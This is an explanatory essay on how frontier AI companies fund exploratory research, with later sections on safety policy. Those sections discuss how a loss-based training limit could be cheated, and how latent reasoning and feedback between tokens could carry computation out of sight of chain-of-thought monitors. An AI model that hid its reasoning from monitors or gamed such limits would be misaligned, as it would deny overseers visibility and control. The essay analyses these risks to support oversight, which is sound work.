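A dispute at OpenAI in early 2026 resembles Langford's. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had helped lead the work on reasoning models, left in January, saying he wanted to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in February that he had asked for more compute and staff, and that the company's leaders, who had more faith in the existing approach, had turned him down. Other researchers complained that it was hard to get resources for work outside the main language models.

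Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term research still took the majority of OpenAI's compute and investment, and that the company had hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves.

Tworek and Chen could both be right. A company can fund hundreds of small projects and still refuse to fund a large one, and a researcher who has already helped produce OpenAI's biggest recent advance will usually ask for something large. Tworek's record makes his complaint harder to dismiss than most, but it also means that OpenAI once backed him on an uncertain idea that became hugely successful.

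OpenAI's record also shows that a public pledge of compute may not protect researchers, even though a pledge with a specific number is the best evidence outsiders could hope for on this test. In July 2023 the company pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on the control of future superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute for crucial research, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

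OpenAI has been much less open in what it publishes since March 2023, when it released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, design and training compute. It cited competition and safety as its reasons.

### Anthropic

Anthropic is the hardest of these companies to judge because it withholds one kind of research. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, it said that it generally doesn't publish work that makes models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress across the industry. New training methods are that kind of work, so a company following this policy would publish almost nothing about them, however many people it had looking for new designs.

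Anthropic has long published research on interpretability, the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. When the company was founded in 2021, this research was unlikely to lead to a product soon. Researchers spent years on very small models before they could find recognisable concepts in a commercial one. By 2025 Anthropic was using the results to check new models before release. For example, researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested to see whether it would behave worse.

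Anthropic's leaders also firmly believe in scaling. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote a note in 2017, while still at OpenAI, called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he argued that clever techniques matter much less than compute, data and a few other ingredients. He has held that belief ever since, yet he has funded interpretability research throughout Anthropic's existence, so a belief in scaling doesn't by itself explain hostility to research.

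Anthropic's low training compute suggests that its researchers have found good new methods. Outsiders can't tell whether these came from a few bold ideas or from hundreds of small refinements.

### DeepSeek and ByteDance

Some of the best public evidence of exploratory work on language models comes from China. In 2024, DeepSeek published GRPO, the algorithm Microsoft AI used for reinforcement learning. The same year, it published multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information a model stores about earlier tokens so that long texts need much less memory. DeepSeek then used this design in the models that made it famous.

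Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, described how this happened in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. The idea grew out of one young researcher's personal interest, and DeepSeek formed a team around it once it looked promising. Liang added that anyone with an idea could use the company's training chips without approval. This is a founder's account of his own company, and DeepSeek was then small enough for such an arrangement to work. Still, it is a rare example that covers researchers' freedom, their access to compute and the route to a product.

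ByteDance set up the Seed Edge programme in early 2025 for long-term and uncertain AI research. According to Chinese press reports, it gave researchers separate compute and longer periods between performance reviews. The longer periods matter because a researcher with an annual review has good reason to avoid a project that will probably produce no results for 18 months.

ByteDance's researchers also publish designs that competitors can use. In 2024 they proposed hyper-connections, which replace the single stream of information between a transformer's layers with several streams that the model learns to mix. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek reported that hyper-connections could make large training runs unstable, and proposed a fix that restricts how the streams can mix. DeepSeek tested the fix, which added 6.7% to training time, on models with up to 27 billion parameters, far larger than any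 used to test the Full-Bandwidth Transformer.

Langford could cite ByteDance's Recycler experiments partly because the company let its researchers try the idea and then tell everyone about it.

### Why most experiments are not open-ended research

Frontier companies use a large share of their compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on running models for users. Most of the research and development compute went to experiments, other research and unreleased models rather than to the final training runs of released models.

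Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $10 billion. Even ten training runs at $140 million each would have made up only about 14% of that. The rest includes the cost of serving customers, so it is unclear how much went to experiments.

Microsoft AI fits the pattern too. Its two large data-mixture runs alone used almost 90% as much compute as MAI-Thinking-1's main run. If it also trained 3,000 models of the smallest size on 100 tokens per active parameter to choose the final mixture, they would add another 17%. Together, these experiments would have used slightly more compute than the main run, not counting any tests of the model's design.

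All of that work, like the comparison of expert counts, served a model that Microsoft AI already intended to build. A company could use 90% of its compute this way and do no open-ended research. Research and development compute also includes failed runs, repeated runs and producing training text, which don't have to involve a new idea either.

Exploratory research can need very little compute at first. One-thousandth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, about $5 million, would have paid for around 1,000 runs as large as the biggest Full-Bandwidth Transformer run. The split of compute between experiments and final runs is therefore a bad measure of open-ended research. A much better measure would be how much compute researchers can use without showing that a planned model needs the result.

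### Are companies doing more research than ever?

Executives can make a reasonable case that their companies still fund open-ended research. Microsoft attributes much of last year's $3.1 billion increase in research and development spending to compute, AI talent and data. Microsoft AI can point to MAI-Base-2's large gain in efficiency. Chen and Hassabis describe long-term research as central to their companies' work.

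Frontier companies probably fund more research than before in absolute terms, even exploratory research. If a company's compute grows tenfold while the exploratory share falls from 20% to 5%, its exploratory researchers still have two and a half times as much as before. They may still feel, with some justification, that they have less compute, because the baselines they have to beat grow with the frontier. A model that was large enough for a persuasive test in 2022 now looks too small.

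This is why an executive can point to a bigger budget while a researcher at the same company sees a growing gap between the largest experiment he can run and the smallest one that would convince his bosses.

The table separates open-ended research of any kind from research on new language-model methods, because a company can fund one generously but not the other.

| Company | Open-ended research of any kind | New methods for language models |
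| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes, in many fields | Yes, but with little sign that its own large models use the results |
| Meta | Yes, though less than before the 2025 cuts | Probably, with more pressure to serve the next model |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, with the strongest record in science | Very likely, though it delays or withholds some papers |
| OpenAI | Yes, by its leaders' account | Yes, but alternatives to the main approach have struggled for resources |
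| Anthropic | Yes, most visibly in interpretability | Probably, but it publishes almost none of this work |
| DeepSeek and ByteDance | Yes, mostly within AI | Yes, with the best public evidence of any company here |

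## Why do companies cut open-ended research, and who takes it up?

A company that discovers something fundamental can rarely keep all the benefit, as Google found with the transformer. Work by the economists Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962 made this the standard explanation for why companies do less basic research than society would want.

### Why a discovery is hard to own

Suppose a new training method would save ten companies $100 million each and would cost $300 million to find. Together the companies would gain $700 million. But if the company that finds the method can't charge the other nine, it loses $200 million, so it has no reason to look.

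*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives three reasons to expect too little research. Research is risky, and nobody can sell full insurance against failure without weakening the inventor's incentive to succeed. Others can learn its results, because using an idea in a product reveals part of it and employees take ideas with them to new jobs. An idea also costs almost nothing to use again, so any price that rewards the inventor will keep some people from using it.

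Ideas are also hard to sell. A buyer doesn't know what an idea is worth until he has heard it, and then he has it for free. Patents solve only part of the problem. Arrow's example was the discovery that a certain metal resists heat. The discoverer might be able to charge people who use the metal, but not another inventor who uses the discovery as a clue and tests related metals. Basic research produces mostly clues of this kind, so Arrow expected companies to neglect it most.

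He thought large corporations could reduce their risk by running many projects, each small compared with their revenue, so that the successes would pay for the failures. Microsoft is well placed to do this because its research and development budget is huge.

In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) still agrees with most of his work from decades earlier but corrects the way he and Arrow had treated uncertainty. They had assumed that people can estimate the probability of each possible outcome, but inventors often fail even to imagine the path a technology ends up taking. This is a problem for rules such as "test an idea if it has a 2% chance of halving our costs", because nobody knows how to estimate the 2%. Nelson's alternative is to let many people try competing ideas and see which ones work.

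He also stopped believing that basic researchers have little interest in practical uses, because his own study of the transistor had persuaded him otherwise. He now placed computer science among the fields that seek deep understanding in order to solve practical problems, a description that fits Langford's work.

The theory is incomplete, because some companies do pay for basic research. The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that a company may have to take part in a research community to keep up with it, according to AcaWiki's summary of his article *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* Research can also convince certain buyers, such as governments, that a company is competent.

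### The decline of the corporate laboratory

General Electric, AT&T, DuPont and Eastman Kodak were among the first American companies to invest in scientific research, at a time when universities did little of the research these companies needed. Inventions from their laboratories included nylon and the transistor. The laboratories had their best years from the 1930s to the 1980s, according to *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora and Belenzon, 2023), which summarises the pair's work with several co-authors on what happened next.

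| Measure | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic and applied research as a share of US business research and development | about 30% (1985) | under 20% (2015) |
| Companies' scientific papers, relative to sales | 100 (1980) | about 50 (2015) |
| Companies' patents, relative to sales | 100 (1980) | about 110 (2015) |
| Award-winning scientists and engineers at companies, relative to sales | 100 (1985) | about 40 (2015) |
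| Papers by DuPont scientists | 749 (1994) | 245 (2015) |
| DuPont's US patents | about 1,600 (1994) | nearly 3,500 (2012) |

Companies kept inventing but did less of the science behind their inventions. DuPont, for example, had published more papers in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in the 1960s than MIT and Caltech combined.

Three of these measures are relative to sales, so they can fall because sales grow faster than research. Companies might also be doing as much science as before but publishing less of it. But publishing less wouldn't explain why research fell as a share of research and development spending. Some of the decline must be real, although the figures don't show how much research companies would have done in absolute terms if nothing had changed.

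Companies probably cut open-ended research partly because rivals can use the results. Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer counted how often patents cite companies' scientific papers. Between 1985 and 2015, citations by rivals rose about tenfold and citations by the company that did the research rose about fivefold. By the end, rivals cited the work roughly twice as often as the company did. These counts come close to measuring Arrow's problem directly, though they don't show how much money anyone made from the research.

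Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2019), in *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem*, suggest that universities first made corporate laboratories possible by training their scientists, and that university research later led to start-ups whose inventions gave companies an attractive alternative to in-house research.

A third possible cause is that companies lost a guaranteed customer. During the Cold War, the US government often rewarded the winner of a research contest with a production contract that nobody else could bid for. Such non-competitive contracts fell from almost 60% of government contracts in 1980 to about 30% by the mid-1990s.

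Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, found that patents now draw less on novel science, and that the drop is correlated with large companies' withdrawal from research. The withdrawal may have caused the drop, or companies may have withdrawn because novel science had become harder to use.

### How well the theory fits AI

Arora and Belenzon name AI as a field where corporate research still flourishes. This is surprising at first, because much of what a company learns from AI research reaches its rivals. Microsoft AI, for instance, built its first reasoning model with help from rivals' papers and former staff.

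A company can keep more of the gain from its research by publishing less, but it then has to do all its own checking. Xiong's group tested the Full-Bandwidth Transformer within about three months of its publication and found weaknesses. If Microsoft had kept the design secret, its own engineers would have had to find them. Secrecy also does little to stop employees from leaving.

The size of AI companies' computing bills helps explain why they still do research. In Arrow's model, an invention that lowers the cost of each unit from c to c′ saves

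(c − c′) × number of units

The saving therefore grows with output, but the cost of the discovery doesn't. A method that cuts computing costs by 1% saves about $400 million a year for a company that spends $10 billion a quarter on computing, roughly what Anthropic spends, but only $1 million for a company that spends $100 million a year. The larger company can pay for a lot of research without selling the results, at least until rivals copy the method and competition forces it to pass the saving on to customers.

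Arrow also described why an established monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer could. If an invention would raise a monopolist's earnings from $600 million to $900 million, the monopolist gains $300 million, while a newcomer who used it to take over the whole market would gain $900 million. Frontier companies aren't monopolists, but they have spent years fitting their software and chips to the transformer, and a radically different design would make some of that work worthless.

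This gives them a reason to avoid replacing the transformer, but not to avoid improving it. Langford's three methods all keep the transformer and, if they work, would save the most money for a company with a very large computing bill, such as Microsoft. The economics of leaks therefore does little to explain why Microsoft's leaders showed no interest.

### A laboratory without a customer

A better explanation is that the people who decide whether to use a method aren't the ones who gain most from it. The head of a team that adopts an untested design will be blamed if the model is late, while the savings from a successful design go to the whole company. Microsoft can easily withstand a hundred failed ideas, but a team that trains one very large model at a time can't risk that model failing. Arrow's insurance therefore protects the shareholders but not the managers who make the decision.

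Selling an idea is also hard inside a company. The team can't know what a method is worth until it tests it, and testing takes its engineers away from work they already know is useful. Arora and Belenzon write that Google Translate needed a lot of help from outside the original research group. Software engineers converted the scientists' code, hardware engineers modified the chips, and database engineers handled the data. Google got all these people to work on the same project, which a research lab can't do on its own authority.

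Langford's lab seems to have had no one who could do this for its work on model design. A lab in that position can produce good papers for years and still look like just an expense, which makes it an easy target when the company cuts costs or reorganises. Moving the lab into the division that trains the models put the researchers next to the people who could use their work, which ought to help, but it also gave that division control over the lab without any obligation to try its methods.

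Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI vice-president, describes similar obstacles in an interview reported by the Chinese journalist 许 in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年*. Researchers with a new design used to face months of difficult programming. If a small test worked, they had to win approval for much more compute and a larger team, and many ideas went no further. Tworek thinks economic incentives and the cost of trial and error push large companies towards the safest kind of scaling.

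His own work on reasoning models did become a product. He credits years of exploratory work by the research team, and leaders such as Jakub Pachocki, who shifted compute to the project at a crucial moment. So a large company can turn an uncertain idea into a product if someone who controls the compute wants it to succeed. As far as outsiders can tell, Langford's methods had no such sponsor at Microsoft AI.

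### The new research companies

Several researchers have left large companies to start their own labs. Fortune (2026) calls these start-ups "neolabs", a new generation of AI laboratories after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their founders disagree widely about what today's models lack.

**AMI Labs.** *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun left Meta to build world models, systems that can predict the results of actions. His design, JEPA, predicts a compressed description of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. A model shown a tree in the wind could learn that the branches will sway without predicting the position of each leaf.

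The company has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In the best demonstration of the idea so far, a robot at Meta using a version called V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen before, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 gave theoretical support for what JEPA learns to predict, but also showed that current models are brittle. In September, the company's head of world models said it was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

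LeCun's idea is closer to some language-model research than his rhetoric suggests. Next-latent prediction, from Langford's group, also has a model predict an internal summary, but in addition to the next token rather than instead of it.

**Safe Superintelligence**, Ilya Sutskever's company, is looking for a better way for AI models to learn. In a November 2025 interview, he said that today's models generalise dramatically worse than people, so they cope badly with situations unlike their training. He hasn't publicly explained how he hopes to fix this. The company raised $1 billion in 2024, according to the certification company AI CERTs, and Sutskever put the total at $3 billion in the interview.

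Sutskever's company had released no product by then. He argued that its disadvantage in compute was smaller than it looked, because larger rivals use much of their compute to serve customers. His argument is fair for research in general, but the company would still be at a disadvantage if his method needed a frontier-sized training run.

Tworek founded Core Automation in 2026 to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, and designs that scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. He particularly wants models that keep learning while people use them. He calls training transformers in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic a losing game for a new company.

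His plan depends on AI agents that write the code for experiments. If agents can shorten an experiment from a month to a day, a small team with enough chips can try about thirty times as many designs. He admits that agents are not yet good at open-ended exploration.

Core Automation raised $100 million at a $1 billion valuation, and by May was in early talks about a round that would value it at about $4 billion, according to Sacra's *Core Automation*. In August it was seeking up to $500 million, according to a regulatory filing reported by Axios (2026). The published accounts describe its plans and its hires from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no results. The fourfold rise in the proposed valuation is therefore better evidence of demand for well-known researchers than of the method's merit.

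**World Labs.** Fei-Fei Li's company, founded in 2024, raised $1 billion in early 2026 at a reported valuation of $5 billion. In September it introduced a model that can produce up to a minute of video with precise camera control, reconstruct a real scene in three dimensions from a few photographs, and simulate surroundings for robots. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) reports that the model, a kind of transformer, improves with more training compute, and that the company expects to keep scaling it.

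Four weeks later, World Labs (2026) announced an agreement to join the chipmaker AMD, saying the next stage of its work required "scaling our efforts" and getting closer to the hardware. The companies expect to complete the deal by the end of 2026.

AI Frontiers moved into Microsoft AI in the same month, but on very different terms. Li's company agreed to the move, she will work directly with AMD's chief executive, and two of her colleagues will keep leading the team with her. Those terms address most of Langford's complaints, though it is too early to know how well they will protect the research.

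Other investors have backed more radical ideas. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, raised more than $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build models that learn entirely from experience rather than human text. The Decoder reported that Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to reduce the amount of data models need and might replace gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's parameters. Adaption Labs raised $50 million for models that adapt cheaply to new tasks.

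These seven companies have raised about $6.4 billion in the rounds mentioned here. That is a large sum for research that brings in almost no revenue, but it is only about two-thirds of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter.

### What universities and public computers can test

University researchers can afford many of the early tests. At the chip price assumed earlier, Xiong's group would have spent about $200 on its largest Full-Bandwidth Transformer run. A well-funded group could also pay for a first test on the small rungs of Microsoft AI's scaling ladder, but a run on the 66-layer rung would cost more than most academic groups can spend on one experiment.

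Arrow suggested a way round this in 1962. If researchers could rent the equipment they needed, he wrote, sponsors could give research contracts to individuals as well as firms. Public computing programmes now do something similar. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's NAIRR pilot gives researchers time on public and donated machines. Europe's JUPITER computer in Germany has about 24,000 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to the H100. Running at 40% of their advertised speed and doing no other work, they could do the computation for Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 run in about a month.

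A Swiss public project has already trained a model with roughly as much computation as MAI-Thinking-1's main pre-training run. In 2025, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The team also used an unusual optimiser, AdEMAMix, and a new activation function, which is a small but basic part of the arithmetic in each layer.

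Apertus shows that public institutions can try new components in a very large run. But the team trained only one model of that size, so nobody knows how much better or worse a conventional version would have been. The team would have needed at least one more run to measure the benefit properly, and other scientists were waiting for the machine. Apertus was also much weaker than the best commercial models, which had far more reinforcement learning.

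Even with more chips, universities would still be at a disadvantage because the best training recipes are secret. Academics have to compare a new method with a public baseline. A method that improves that baseline by 20% may add nothing at OpenAI, whose engineers might already have found another way to get the same gain.

Academic researchers are better placed to explain why a method works, repeat other people's tests and report failures. Nelson thought basic research generally belonged in universities and public laboratories because their researchers are more likely to make everything public. This openness is an important advantage now that start-ups are becoming secretive too. According to ClawBeat, AMI Labs and World Labs are reluctant to discuss their product plans, partly because they don't want to attract competitors.

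### Is the research disappearing or moving?

Most of the evidence suggests that exploratory AI research is moving, some of it between large companies. The publication Transformer reported that OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the original transformer paper, from Google DeepMind to study new designs. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, sees about a 50% chance that human-level AI will need one or two more big ideas, which gives the company a strong reason to keep looking for them.

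Work like Langford's is most at risk. Investors will pay for an attempt to replace language models because success could create a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A method that cuts the cost of training an existing model by 15% is much harder to build a company around. Its inventors would have to sell it to a handful of frontier companies, and they couldn't prove its value without explaining how it works. They could use it to train their own large model, but that would take billions of dollars even with the 15% saving.

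Universities can test such a method on small models, but only a company with a lot of compute can find out whether it works on large ones and profit from the result. If frontier companies won't try it, the method may stay in the literature until one of them changes its mind. Arora and Belenzon describe a similar gap in the wider economy, where start-ups and universities find it difficult to replace corporate projects that are large and combine several kinds of expertise.

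The new companies also depend on the laboratories their founders left. LeCun, Silver, Sutskever and Tworek all spent years at large AI companies, where they learned to run big experiments and earned the reputations that let them raise so much money. If the large companies stop training people to do exploratory research, there will be fewer such founders in ten years.

Investors are patient in some respects. AMI Labs raised money with no plans to generate revenue, and Ineffable Intelligence will probably have no product for a long time. An investor with shares in many companies can also accept that most of them will fail, as Arrow hoped large corporations would. And investors can't easily move a start-up's researchers to a more urgent project, the way Microsoft moved researchers from AI Frontiers.

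But a start-up has to keep persuading people to give it more money. World Labs agreed to join a large company about two years after its founding, even though it had raised $1 billion that same year. Investors can also profit from such a sale before anyone knows whether the research idea is right, so their willingness to fund the research doesn't prove that they will wait for the answer. A large company can wait much longer if its leaders want to, and Microsoft's work on its quantum computer has lasted longer than most venture funds do.

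Funding also depends on fashion. In March, Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, had just raised more than $1 billion for the company, which builds world models. He predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funding.

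## What does the choice between scale and new methods mean for safety?

A start-up that replaced the transformer would affect both safety and who earns money from AI. Regulators and safety researchers base their plans on how today's models improve, and a new method can disrupt those plans more than a bigger data centre does. A company could therefore prefer scaling for safety as well as profit. This argument has some merit, although scaling causes several of the same problems.

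### What a loss curve can predict

A developer can use a scaling law to estimate the loss of a model it hasn't trained yet, but it is much harder to predict what the model will be able to do at that loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's test text, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as remarking that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels of loss.

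Scaling gives some warning. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. By the exponent from the 2020 scaling study, a developer with unchanged methods would need roughly five to nine times the compute to reach that range from 0.76, though this estimate is rough because the exponent ignores the irreducible loss. A company has to obtain the chips for a run of that size, and suppliers and investors will probably notice. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, better methods would reduce the loss by about as much in a year on chips the company already has.

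New methods can also make models more capable without lowering their loss. OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of the company's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the loss curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. But GPT-4o and o3 also had similar losses and very different abilities, which supports the same conclusion. Anyone who tracked only loss would have thought OpenAI had stalled while it was developing its most important recent method.

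The loss has fallen steeply since GPT-5.3, so extrapolating the flat stretch would also have been wrong. Langford concedes that scaling is predictable, but this mostly helps the company planning the run, because outsiders don't know how much compute the company will use or which improvements it has ready.

### Pachocki's common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to share more of what they know. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes pre-training as building a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. He thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. Loss measures that progress, so he proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to some agreed standard. His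 example of such a standard is a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning.

Suleyman replied with Microsoft's score of 0.819 and pledged to publish the division's pre-training progress. Kaplan released Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. Publishing has a drawback, because competitors can see where a company stands. It is also much less than Pachocki asked for, since a company can report its loss every month without agreeing to stop at a particular value.

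A limit on loss, unlike a limit on compute, treats scaling and better pre-training methods alike. A company that reached a loss of 0.70 with a clever design would have to stop there, just like one that used ten times the chips.

The main weakness of a limit on pre-training loss is that companies can improve a model's reasoning after pre-training, which leaves the base model's loss unchanged. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI did up to GPT-5.2. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then help build even better ones despite the limit.

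Comparing companies is a smaller problem. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If an Anthropic model predicted a passage exactly as well as an OpenAI model that scores 0.80, but split it into 30% more tokens, its loss per token would be about 0.62. It would then seem to have passed a limit of 0.70 that neither model had really reached. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and others replied that this is easy to adjust for, which is true if everyone agrees on the adjustment.

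A company could also cheat a limit on loss. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that could be extremely capable but never writes the letter Z, so its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite. Auditors would catch that trick, but they would find it harder to judge a company that had changed its training objective for good reasons. For example, a limit on loss would tend to underrate models trained with next-latent prediction, which helped with planning puzzles but didn't lower loss.

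Larsen and colleagues also worry that, while the limit held, researchers could keep finding better methods that nobody was allowed to use in a large run. If the limit ended, or a company broke it, those methods would allow very fast growth, and a thief could use them at any time. The three still favour the proposal because they think a delay is worth having even if some of the progress is made up later.

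They would like it much more if it also restricted algorithmic progress in pre-training. That rule would stop much of the work Langford wants companies to fund and much of Microsoft AI's hill climbing. People who want to slow AI down therefore have a reason to be less enthusiastic about exploratory research than people who only want companies to spend their money well.

### Laws that count operations

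Laws already use training compute as a rough measure of a model's ability. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for reinforcement learning.

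Better methods weaken such thresholds. If efficiency improves sixfold in a year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10^25 the next year. The table shows the same calculation for the lower and higher estimates that Ho and colleagues got from different generations of Llama models.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed now | After one year | After two years |
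| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 20 times | 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

After about 15 months, at the central estimate, a developer could stay below the European threshold while building a model that would once have been exactly at California's.

Pre-training MAI-Base-2 probably took between 2.6 and 3.9 × 10^25 operations, which is over the European threshold and well under California's. By Microsoft's figures, the methods used for the model's predecessor would have needed at least 6.3 times as many operations to reach the same loss. That would be at least 1.6 × 10^26, which is over California's threshold too. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models also stayed below California's threshold.

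Microsoft got its gain from hill climbing, so a law based on compute can miss gains from careful engineering as easily as gains from a radical new design. A radical design would be worse mainly because its gain could come all at once, before legislators had time to respond.

Compute thresholds still have practical advantages. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but learns the model's loss only during training and its abilities later still. It is also hard for a company to misreport the number of computing operations by a large factor when a supplier knows how many chips it has. Companies tend to use better methods to build stronger models rather than cheaper ones, as Microsoft did, so their largest runs move back up towards the thresholds. The European Commission can change its threshold or designate a model that falls below it.

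A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because gains in compute efficiency seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers caps on compute and thinks any scheme has to limit AI research as well as training runs. The two are talking about different uses of compute. A limit on the operations in one training run doesn't account for better methods, but a cap on all the compute a company uses for AI development would slow the search for those methods, because experiments need chips.

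### Reasoning that people can read

A person or another model can check a reasoning model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes, for signs of cheating or deception. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper on how to measure how well this works, found that it works better in practical settings than monitoring only the model's actions. Frontier models were generally easy to monitor, though not perfectly so.

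This is partly because a standard transformer with 24 layers can't carry a computation through more than 24 layers without outputting text, so on hard problems it has to write out intermediate results.

The Full-Bandwidth Transformer doesn't have this restriction. Over 100 tokens, its feedback could carry a computation through 2,400 layers without any of it appearing in the text. Each feedback step can also carry up to about 24,600 bits (1,536 internal numbers at 16 bits each), compared with 17 bits for a written token. A real model would use only part of that capacity, but a small part would be enough to keep something important out of its written reasoning.

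*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had already described readable reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" and counted designs that reason in internal numbers among the threats to it. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and outside groups wrote the paper. Langford's colleagues acknowledge the problem in their paper on the Full-Bandwidth Transformer. ByteDance, by contrast, presents latent reasoning as Recycler's selling point in the title of its paper on Recycler.

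It is unclear how much information a monitor would lose in practice. The Full-Bandwidth Transformer still writes out reasoning, and the classifier test with matching counts showed that its internal numbers can be partly interpreted. But the researchers in that test knew which fact to look for, and detecting an unexpected plan is much harder.

Avoiding such designs would not be enough to keep reasoning readable. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported on two indirect measures of how hard a model is to monitor: how well it can solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning. Some changes in architecture improved reasoning without written steps, but so did a lower loss in the base model. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control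 over the written reasoning. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect, but expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower loss can do more without writing their reasoning down. If that relationship holds, every improvement on Microsoft AI's scaling ladder has a small cost in monitoring, whether it comes from more chips, cleaner data or a new optimiser. The post also cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers several times before it chooses a token. Looping can add to the effect. If the report is right, a leading company has already put a design with this drawback into a major product.

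Companies can recover some of the loss by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, because longer written reasoning is typically easier to monitor. Such a model can match a larger one that reasons briefly, but it costs more to run, so few companies will choose it voluntarily while they compete on price.

These findings make a reasonable safety case against feedback between tokens, the most ambitious of Langford's three methods, but a much weaker case against the other two. Next-latent prediction uses an extra network that developers can discard after training, so the model still relies on written text for long computations. Dion3 only makes training cheaper, so it affects monitoring in the same indirect way as buying more chips. Langford doesn't report that anyone at Microsoft AI raised monitoring as an objection to his work.

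### AI that improves AI

In November, Suleyman called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, as Abhijith M B (2026) reports in *Really, really nervous*. At the end of the month he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). This is consistent with his pledge a year earlier that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us", which Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025).

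The worry is a loop in which an AI system finds a better way to train models, the resulting model is better at finding improvements, and people understand less of each successive round. In an interview reported by Dataconomy, Suleyman said he saw no self-improving systems yet, but thought that abilities such as improving their own code might emerge within five to ten years. Part of that has already happened at Anthropic, where Claude now leads a sizeable share of the research and development work.

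A preference for scaling could in principle slow the loop. Chips and data centres take time to build, and an AI system can't do much to speed that up. A company that only bought more of them would also leave its AI systems few improvements to find.

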